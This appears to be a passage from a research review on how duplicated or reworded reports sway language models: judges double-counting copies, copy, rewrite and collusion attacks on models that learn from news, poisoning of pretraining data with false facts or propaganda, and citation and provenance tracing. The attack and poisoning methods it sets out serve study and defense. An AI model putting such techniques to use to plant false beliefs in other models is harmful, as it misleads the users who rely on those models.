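*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. The second copy gives him no new evidence. Two newspapers that based their stories on one agency report would give him some extra evidence, but less than two that had investigated separately.

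Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate the difference for an artificial case. A claim is either true or false, and each report about it has a 65% chance of being right. Three reports from one source all agree. How much the second and third add depends on the correlation between the reports' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are exact copies. If the three together are worth w independent reports, somebody who starts at 50% should end at the probability p given by

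log(p / (1 − p)) = w × log(0.65 / 0.35)

| Correlation | Worth in independent reports (w) | Probability that the claim is true (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Ten independent reports would raise the probability to 99.8%, while ten copies would leave it at 65%.

Double counting could happen at three points. A user or a search tool may put several copies in a model's prompt. A model acting as a judge may read several copies when it decides whether another model should learn a claim. Or the copies may be in the training text itself, with no judge reviewing them first.

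### Copies in the prompt

Metales and colleagues tested four models as judges: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4 (14 billion), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed each judge a claim, sometimes with news reports above it, and asked whether the claim was true. Many claims were about invented people, such as where Ta Tasken was born, so the judges could not already know the answer. Each report was one sentence with the name of an invented outlet. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

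The table gives the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted:

| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies with note | 10 copies | 10 copies with note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 44% | 51% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 50% | 57% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

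Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of these claims. With three copies of a report instead of one, Llama 3.2's answer changed from false to true on 52 claims and phi4's on 55, and neither model's answer changed from true to false on any claim. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant. Flash had little room for an increase because it already accepted almost any claim supported by a single report.

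The rise from one report to three does not prove double counting, because two reporters could easily write the same nine-word sentence about where somebody was born, and a judge might reasonably treat identical short sentences as separate reports. The results with the note are better evidence because the note rules out this possibility. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4.

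Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem and rejected too many claims when given the note. It accepted none of the false claims with the note, but had accepted 64% of them based on one report without a note. Ten copies of a report should count as much as one, so a model that counted sources correctly would have stayed near 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim about an invented person. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, it gave that answer for every claim with the note. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the claim. Labeling Carrow's article with a note that five pages share one source could therefore lead Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject the correct parts of the article along with the passenger figure.

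Further tests changed one detail of the prompt at a time:

- When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. For these two judges, different outlet names were a large part of what made copies persuasive.
- A table listing the same wire-story number beside each report worked better than the note for Flash (49% accepted) and Llama 3.2 (42%). It worked about as well for Pro (1%) and did nothing for phi4 (88%).
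- A false note saying that the copies were independent did not significantly increase acceptance by any judge.
- With three differently worded reports and a note calling them rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Flash still accepted 97%.
- Attributing the copies to Reuters, AP and the BBC did not make them more convincing. Acceptance by phi4 fell to 55% and by Pro to 50%, perhaps because identical text from three rival organizations looks suspicious.

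It is unclear why Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, since it still accepted 93% of claims when three copies were mixed with seven reports on other subjects. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance with ten copies only from 50% to 61%. Both models still rejected the claims less consistently with ten copies than with one report.

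Prior knowledge gave the judges some protection against repeated falsehoods. For false claims that contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. Copies also made the judges more willing to accept legitimate updates to known facts, so a judge that ignored repetition would miss some of these updates. A claim about an obscure ferry route is much closer to the claims about invented people than to those about well-known facts.

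#### Repetition against reputation

Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair disagreed about one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured how much the model's probabilities changed when they added a source name above each table.

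Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The researchers then set one government table against a majority from social media, in three arrangements:

| Social media side | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
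| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer in the first and third arrangements but kept the government's answer in the second. Repeating the table had about five times the effect of naming a second user.

This conflicts with the result for Llama 3.2, which had accepted no claims when three copies came from one outlet. The 3-billion-parameter version was also among the 13 models here, and it did favour a table that one user had posted twice. But the tasks differed. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two values and compared the probabilities, so a small shift in probability could change the answer, whereas the judges had to declare a single claim true or false. Most of the 13 models also rarely used an option to say that the question had no answer.

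Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They trained it on pairs of tables in which one table was repeated, and rewarded it for giving the same probabilities the original model gave without the repetition. They also used a prompt about credibility in the test. When a government table competed with a repeated table from no named source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

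The method worked for kinds of source that were not in the fine-tuning data. But the repeated tables were identical, so a program that deleted duplicate tables from the prompt would have solved this problem without any training, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not test shortened or reworded copies, which are a harder case.

#### Newer models and known dependence

Newer models can handle dependent reports well when the prompt gives all the necessary numbers. In their prompts, Shao and colleagues described two sources with three reports each, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. They compared each model's answer with the exact probability, then repeated the question with an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source.

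When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed in all 744 cases the instruction to count each source once, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error of the count-once rule, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's answers with independent reports and improved them with exact copies. A rule to count every source once can therefore discard good evidence if a developer applies it to reporters who work for the same outlet but investigate separately.

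The test used no news text. A model that receives three articles about a ferry is not given a figure for how strongly they depend on each other, so it would have to infer this from the wording, credits and dates. Llama 3.2 and phi4 failed to use the figure even when the note supplied it.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that recognizing copies would be enough to stop a model from counting them separately. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, several messages in a row generally affected a model less than the sum of their separate effects, which limits the damage from repetition. However, a model could correctly classify an answer as invalid in one test and still adopt it in another, at rates of 93% to 100% on one kind of logic problem. A model that identifies two reports as copies when asked may likewise still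 count both.

### Copies judged before a model learns from them

Some developers want models to keep learning from the news, so they have to choose which claims to train on. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the researchers behind the judge experiment, tested the common method of training on the claims the model predicts least well. Lies about familiar facts are very hard to predict, so a model trained this way absorbed nearly all of them. A model trained on randomly chosen claims absorbed a similar share of the lies.

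Metales and colleagues then tried judging each claim before the model trained on it. They simulated 30 days of reports about 500 true claims and 171 lies. Half of the true claims came from a single copy chain and the rest from two or three independent chains. The lies came in one of three forms:

- In the copy attack, one source published the lie and ten others reprinted it word for word.
- In the rewrite attack, the ten copies were in different words.
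- In the collusion attack, two sources agreed to publish the same lie, but neither copied the other.

A simulated detector linked verbatim copies to their chain with the recall the researchers had measured on edited reprints, 0.92, and linked no rewrites. The table compares rules for accepting a claim. Except in the first three rows, phi4 was the judge:

| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Colluding lies |
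|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accept after three reports | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Accept after two chains | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Show the judge all reports | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Show the judge one report per chain | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Accepting a claim only after three reports was the worst rule for copied lies, because a lie reprinted ten times passes it while most true claims don't. The rule stopped lies from colluding sources simply because only two sources colluded.

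Waiting for two independent chains sounds much safer, but it depends on the detector catching every copy. The detector links one copy with probability 0.92, so it links all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. In the other cases it misses at least one, and the missed copy looks like a second source. The chance that a lie gets through is therefore

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

With 20 copies, the chance would be 0.81, so the attacker benefits from sending more. To keep the chance below 5% with ten copies, the detector would need a recall of about 99.5%. The rule also rejects every true story that only one outlet has, so it would reject Carrow's article even if the article were accurate.

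Showing a judge one report from each detected chain worked better, because a missed copy only adds a little evidence and does not automatically decide the matter. It reduced the copied lies that all four judges accepted, at a small cost in true claims:

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | Loss of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 4.2 points |
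| phi4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.2 points |

Calculated from the unrounded results, the reductions range from 0.10 for Flash to 0.24 for phi4. Flash gained the least because it usually accepted a claim after one report. The filter had the most effect on the judges that relied on repetition, but those judges performed poorly without it. When Llama 3.2 was given all the reports, 41% of the claims it accepted were lies, compared with 25% if the learner had accepted every claim.

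#### Real articles and colluding sources

The simulation drew each detector result at random, so the researchers repeated the test with real detectors and 15,084 articles from CC-News. They inserted a claim after the first line of each article. Copied lies went into real chains of reprints, and reworded ones into sets of ten phi4 rewrites. This time the pipeline used both the text detector and the entity-novelty test, which looks for names and numbers that an earlier report lacks. Only phi4 and Llama 3.2 served as judges:

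| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied lies | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Reworded lies | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Colluding lies | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True claims | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The result for copied lies is inflated because the text detector had originally found those chains, so it was almost certain to find them again. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem. They are better than the simulation predicted, partly because the detector's misses were not independent. It tended either to link all ten rewrites of an article or to miss several of them. Among 20 sets of plain rewrites, it missed at least one copy in 15% of the sets. If the misses had been independent and equally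 frequent, that figure would have been 46%.

Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by ten points because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. The test is also easier than judging real news in one respect, because the judges read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name. They did not have to find the claim in an article full of other claims and qualifications.

Filtering copies did not help against collusion. The two colluding sources had not copied each other, so there was no link to detect, and a rule that required two chains before accepting a claim accepted 99% of their lies. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text, at who owns the outlets, when they published, and whether they share errors, but have not tested these signals.

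Honest mistakes can get through in a similar way. The filter shows the judge the earliest report in each chain, so the judge would still see 40,000 even after *Tideway*'s correction.

### Copies in training text

In the simulated stream, training on every copy made almost no difference to how many lies a model absorbed, even though next-token training counts a copy towards the loss just as it would an independent report. A student model that trained on every report absorbed 86% of the copied lies about invented people, compared with 83% for one that trained on each claim only when it first appeared. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 7.1 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero.

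"Learning once" meant accepting a claim once and rehearsing it repeatedly, so this result does not mean that a single exposure is usually enough. The student, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained in rounds on 16 new reports and 32 older claims from a memory of accepted ones. Each round had eight steps of 16 examples. If the batches drew evenly on the 48 claims, the model trained on each one between two and three times in its first round, and it might train on the claim again in later rounds. Copies also had little room to increase a rate that was already 83%.

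The experiment is still useful to anyone building such a learner. Removing a lie's other copies doesn't help once the lie has entered the memory, so the filter has to run before the judge's decision.

#### How much false text changes an answer

Two other studies trained models on much larger doses of false text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a corpus about 52 well-known facts and nothing else. Each fact had a false rival, such as a ball for the object that hockey players hit, and both versions appeared in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums and social media. The training settings work out at about 900 statements per fact. The researchers varied the proportion that were false:

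| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract lists the 50% condition, which had equal numbers of true and false statements, among those that changed more than 55% of answers. The detailed results do not support this, because the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time in that condition. They may have favored the true version because of what they already knew.

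As the share of false statements grew, unclear answers did not become more common, so the models mostly replaced one answer with another. A model would often keep its preference over many training steps and then switch suddenly. When the training data contained only false statements, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. A developer who checks a model only occasionally during training could therefore see no warning.

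The false statements came in many styles and formats. Churina and colleagues did not compare them with exact copies, so their results describe the effect of repeating a claim, not of reposting one article.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested whether repeating a falsehood also changes how a model uses a fact. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. The false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models.

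When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The same models then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of four cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule used their answers to choose one of eight cities. Compared with training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of games that ended in the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. It also caused other wrong choices, so accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Asking a model directly about the ferry's passengers could therefore exaggerate how often the wrong figure affects its other work, and a correct answer would not guarantee that the figure had no effect.

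#### Real posts and a later correction

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers put 100 passages from the posts into 256,000 tokens of training text, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens.

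After this training, a small Qwen model claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the false claims. In a variation, training on passages with the correct number but the words "arrests for arson" still produced false arrest claims in 58% of answers, so the false story did not depend on the false number.

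The exact number appeared in 22 of 48 replies at first and in 3 after further training, but the estimates stayed too high. Decisions that depended on whether the count exceeded 50 or 100 were wrong in 78 of 96 cases at first and in 86 of 96 later. Some of this was general drift, because errors also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68. If the same happened with Carrow's figure, a model might stop giving the number 40,000 but still describe the winter ferry as busy.

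Corrections had mixed results. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the true capitals in the training text with false ones, then trained the models on the true ones. The models again preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones from the start, the models recovered most of their ability after correction, reaching 82.7%. These experiments used small models and only three runs each, and similar tests with Llama and Gemma were inconclusive because the extra training also damaged models that had seen no false text.

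### Forgetting and repetition during pretraining

Copies of a claim in a pretraining corpus are spread among billions of unrelated pages, so a model has time to forget one copy before it reaches the next. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this in OLMo, an open model whose developers had saved versions from different stages of training. They resumed pretraining from these versions and inserted passages about fictional subjects. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, some appeared ten times in different words, and some appeared only once.

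After each insertion, the model assigned a higher probability to the facts in the passage, but the gain then shrank. The first encounter had the largest effect. This agrees with the small difference between training on a lie once and training on every copy of it. In OLMo, however, the gain from one encounter kept fading because nothing in later training reinforced it.

Chang and colleagues described the forgetting with a simple rule. If R is the share of the gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last insertion, then between steps t₁ and t₂ it changes by about

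−a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore loses the same amount every time the number of steps doubles. A larger a means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a had these values:

| Tokens seen before the test | Original sentence, after exact copies | Original sentence, after paraphrases | Combined facts, after exact copies | Combined facts, after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
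| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The "combined facts" columns come from questions that required several sentences of the passage. The model mostly forgot faster after exact copies, with an exception in the last row. Exact copies also produced larger initial gains, but by the end of the test, copies and paraphrases had left the model with about the same improvement. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that ten identical copies teach a fact no more durably than ten paraphrases.

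Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval between encounters with a fact is too long, the model loses everything it gained from one encounter before the next and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Carrow's article and its five copies would probably be too far apart in a corpus of trillions of tokens, except for the two posts on the same forum page. A wire story on hundreds of sites, or a page that a crawler saved in dozens of snapshots, is more likely to recur soon enough. If this explanation is right, copies can matter much more in pretraining than in the simulated news stream, because they provide the repetition that the student's memory provided there.

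Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the effect of dose in models that they pretrained from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They wrote short texts like web comments that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed 40 of them repeatedly into the training data. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model the rate was 52.5% without the comments, and it increased as follows:

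| Share of training tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Graf and colleagues tested how repetition affects a model's opinions about companies. Repeating the text ten times as much strengthened the effect at first, but another tenfold increase added almost nothing. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, removed most of the effect even though it did not address the companies. In the smallest model it removed much less, about 60% at the highest level of repetition. A model may retain specific facts differently from opinions.

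Even the lowest dose was large compared with the number of copies a reposted article typically has. At about 40 training tokens per parameter, 0.001% of the largest model's data is around 520,000 tokens. That is enough to repeat each of 40 short comments a few hundred times, while Carrow's mistake has only six copies.

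## Experiments on naming and tracing the source of a text

A reader who wants to find the source of a sentence from a language model can ask the model who wrote it, or she can use a tool that compares the output with the model's training documents, if she has access to one. Unless the model can search the web, it has to answer from memory, and it may have memorized the passage without learning the author's name. A tracing tool can find the passage in the training documents but point to a scraper's copy instead of the original.

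### Naming an author from memory

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built AttriBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can attribute short quotations to their authors. They started with 500,000 quotations, kept those of 5 to 30 words, and removed any author's name from the end of the text. They then matched authors of different races and genders who had similar numbers of Google results, so that fame would not distort comparisons between groups. This produced two sets, one with 7,964 quotations by 2,968 Black and White men and women, and another with 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

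The researchers tested 11 models. When they asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 was right for 26.7% of the quotations in the set of Black and White authors and 22.6% in the other set. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's scores were similar, and at least six of the other models scored below 10% on both sets. The benchmark listed the wrong author for only two of 200 quotations checked by hand, so bad labels do not explain the low scores. The researchers switched off reasoning in nearly all the models that offer it, and newer models may do better.

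Accuracy rose with an author's fame in every model. More pages probably link a famous author's name to her words, but guessing may also contribute. Berman and colleagues point out that a model can name a person who seems likely to have said such a thing, and that it is more likely to guess a famous person. Every author in the benchmark had at least 1,000 Google results, so the scores probably overstate accuracy for a writer as obscure as Ines Carrow. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were also about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group of equally famous authors.

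The researchers also asked the models to summarize the context in which a quotation was written. GPT-5.1 did not name the author for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. Omitting the name isn't necessarily a mistake, since the prompt did not ask for it, but the difference between groups is hard to justify.

In another version, the prompt included the quotation and four similar ones, each with its author's name. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author in 4% to 12% of cases, depending on the group, and GPT-OSS-120B failed in 15% to 32%. These figures include both missing and wrong names. They suggest that a model could leave out Carrow's name even when the properly credited reprint is in its prompt.

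AttriBench doesn't test whether miscredited copies cause the errors. The researchers dropped any quotation that the original collection listed under several authors, which removed the cases where such copies are most likely to matter. For 3,188 of the remaining quotations, they counted the pages that Google reported as containing both the full quotation and the author's name. The median was between 30 and 36 pages in each group, so a few dozen pages with the right name are often not enough for a model to name the author correctly. They didn't count pages with the wrong name or no name. A useful next step would be to check whether models' wrong answers match the wrong names on the web, although a match would not prove that the copies caused the error.

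### Training a model to cite documents

In their 2024 study of *source-aware training*, Khalifa and colleagues tried to teach a model which document each fact came from:

1. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's last names.
2. They inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued the pretraining of a model with 1.1 billion parameters.
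3. They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.
4. They asked questions about the other half and checked which identifiers the model gave.

Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly, perhaps because the model linked it to the document rather than to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model gave the right one for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Using random numbers as identifiers lowered this to 39.8%. Repeating the identifier also made the training text about 80% longer. A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well, however, if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

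Each fact in the main corpus was in exactly one document, so the main experiment did not test copies. In a side experiment, the researchers copied a document's facts into other, randomly chosen documents. This improved the model's answers but not its citations. Shuffling the sentences within the document improved both. Partial reposts may also teach a model what an article contains without strengthening the link between that content and its source.

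Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested a similar method on more realistic text. They used about 392 million tokens from Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with each document's title as its identifier. In *passive indexing*, the title follows each chunk of the document. *Active indexing* adds exercises written by language models. Some exercises name a document and ask about its contents, while others ask about several documents and give an answer that cites their titles. The exercises contained seven times as many tokens as the original corpus.

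The table shows citation precision, the percentage of a model's citations that were correct, for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Source of the documents | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Common Crawl | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Qwen did fairly well on Wikipedia without any indexing because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 23.0% on Wikipedia and 0% on both Common Crawl and scientific papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1 because the researchers could restrict Qwen's citations to titles that exist in the corpus, but not GPT-4.1's.

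The researchers also gave the model text from the fictional documents and asked for the title. After passive indexing, it named 27.0% of the documents when given the full text but 5.8% when given only part of it. More passes over the same data raised these figures to 74.6% and 10.6%. With active indexing, they were 95.2% and 72.8%. A model that can identify Carrow's article from the complete text might therefore fail to identify it from the 300 words in the forum post (c).

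Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates and renamed documents with identical titles before training, so this experiment doesn't test copies either. Marsh's page has the same headline as Carrow's. If the merging step missed that copy in a real corpus, the renaming step would give one of the two pages a new title written by a language model. A title also gives incomplete credit, because the model could correctly cite "The Last Winter Ferry" without being able to name its author.

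### Web addresses and the scraper's page

Web addresses take less work to use as identifiers because corpora usually include them already. Placing them above documents makes pretraining more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, a model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens to match the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic gave no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) explains that the domain usually indicates a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address tends to indicate its topic. Domains alone helped, but less than full addresses.

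Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested training with metadata on artificial languages generated from grammar rules. It helped when a prompt was long enough for the model to infer the text's hidden properties. This suggests that addresses mainly help a model learn what kinds of text exist, which is different from learning to cite.

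Huang and colleagues note that source hints placed before a text can steer a model but don't teach it to cite. This is probably because a model that sees the address first learns to predict the text from the address, but gets no practice predicting the address from the text.

Suppose deduplication has removed *Tideway*'s page and the reprint, and only Marsh's page remains. None of these methods would recover the credit:

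| Method | What accompanies Carrow's text | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier after every sentence | The identifier of Marsh's page | To cite Marsh's page for Carrow's facts |
| Titles with exercises | "The Last Winter Ferry" | To cite the right headline without naming Carrow or *Tideway* |
| Address above the text | Marsh's domain | To expect writing like Carrow's on a scraper site |

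A test like the one by Khalifa and colleagues checks whether the model names the document it trained on, so it would count a citation of Marsh's page as correct. Better citation training would then make the model more likely to send readers to the scraper.

If *Tideway*'s page, the reprint and Marsh's page all remain in the training data with different identifiers, the same text is paired with three identifiers. The model minimizes its loss by giving each one a probability of one third. If Marsh has put the article on four domains, there are six pages, and the probability of *Tideway*'s identifier falls to one sixth. A developer could prevent this by giving every copy the original publisher's identifier, but would first have to find the copies and identify the original publisher.

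### Tracing output through exact matches

A tracing tool doesn't depend on what the model has learned about sources. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool for OLMo models, whose developers have released all their training data. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents and takes 4.5 seconds for an average response. It works as follows:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
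2. Keep those that are longest and contain the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve the documents that contain each stretch. If there are more than ten, choose ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and the response, giving more weight to rare words.

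Suppose an OLMo model writes a sentence from the passage in Carrow's article, and the training data contains the original, the reprint, Marsh's page and the forum page. The tool can retrieve all four. But *Tideway*'s page and Marsh's have nearly the same text, so their relevance scores will be close, and Marsh's could come first. The reader can usually open a document and look up its web address, which might help her recognize the magazine. If deduplication has deleted *Tideway*'s page, the tool cannot show it.

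The tool can also miss the original of a widely copied article. If 200 pages contain a sentence from a wire story and the tool picks ten at random, the chance that it includes the original is only 5%. Several matching sentences would improve the odds, because the tool draws a separate sample for each. Liu, Blanton and colleagues report that most matching stretches occur no more than ten times in the training data, so most are unaffected.

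The developers warn against treating the results as citations or as causes of the output. A model may have learned a passage partly from altered copies, which an exact search can miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens, but for pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many other files also contained. Word changes in a long quotation could cause the same problem, but the test did not include articles.

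### Removing one copy when others remain

To find out whether a document affected a model, a researcher can train models with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorization* of a document x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

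Accuracy is the share of tokens in a text that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The researchers took about two million documents from RealNews and trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of them. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not. The researchers did the same with C4 and Wikipedia.

The researchers can also use the same models to measure how training on one document affects predictions of another, which they call *counterfactual influence*. In one example, the training data contained an Associated Press story about Pope Benedict XVI from one website, and the held-out data contained almost the same story from another. Training on the first copy improved accuracy on the second by 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can learn an article's wording from another site's copy.

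The method works less well when the training data contains several copies of a text. About 38,000 RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between counterfactual memorization and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Documents with more copies thus tended to score as less memorized, although in the injection experiments copies made a model more likely to retain a text. The two results are compatible because the models trained without a document had often been trained on a copy of it, which made the document itself appear less important.

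A simplified calculation for *Tideway*'s page, the reprint and Marsh's page shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model predicts 30% of the article's tokens correctly if it has seen no copy, and 80% if it has seen one or more. Each page is in a random quarter of the training sets. Models trained with *Tideway*'s page are 80% accurate. Among the others, the chance that both remaining copies are also missing is 0.75², or 56.25%, so their average accuracy is

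0.5625 × 30% + 0.4375 × 80% = 51.9%

The page's counterfactual memorization is therefore 28.1 points, although the article as a whole improves accuracy by 50. With k copies the score is 50 × 0.75^(k−1). The table compares this with the effects of removing one copy or all copies from the full corpus:

| Number of copies | Remove one from the full corpus | Score with random quarters | Remove all |
|---|---|---|---|
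| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 28.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.8 | 50 |

If a developer deleted only *Tideway*'s page and retrained the model, its accuracy on the article would not change, because the other two copies would supply the same information. The developer might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing from Carrow. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that removing a document removes only the information that no other document contains.

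The assumption that one copy is enough exaggerates the problem. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect with 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. The near-duplicates had the same question, and four of the five had one token of the answer replaced. The researchers trained 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of the records. *Self-influence* is how much including a record lowered the model's loss on that same record:

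| Measure | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the real one (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

If any one copy had been enough, self-influence would have fallen to about 0.09, because all four other copies are missing from only 6.25% of the training sets. The measured value is much higher, so additional copies kept helping the model. The model came much closer to reproducing records with near-duplicates than unique ones, yet their self-influence was only about a third as high. A publisher who relied on self-influence alone could badly underestimate how well a model reproduces an article that has copies.

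The last row of the table suggests a way to detect this. If one document influences the output far more than any other, it is probably the only copy. If several have almost equal influence, a researcher should check whether they are copies of one another. Comparing their influence cannot show which is the original.

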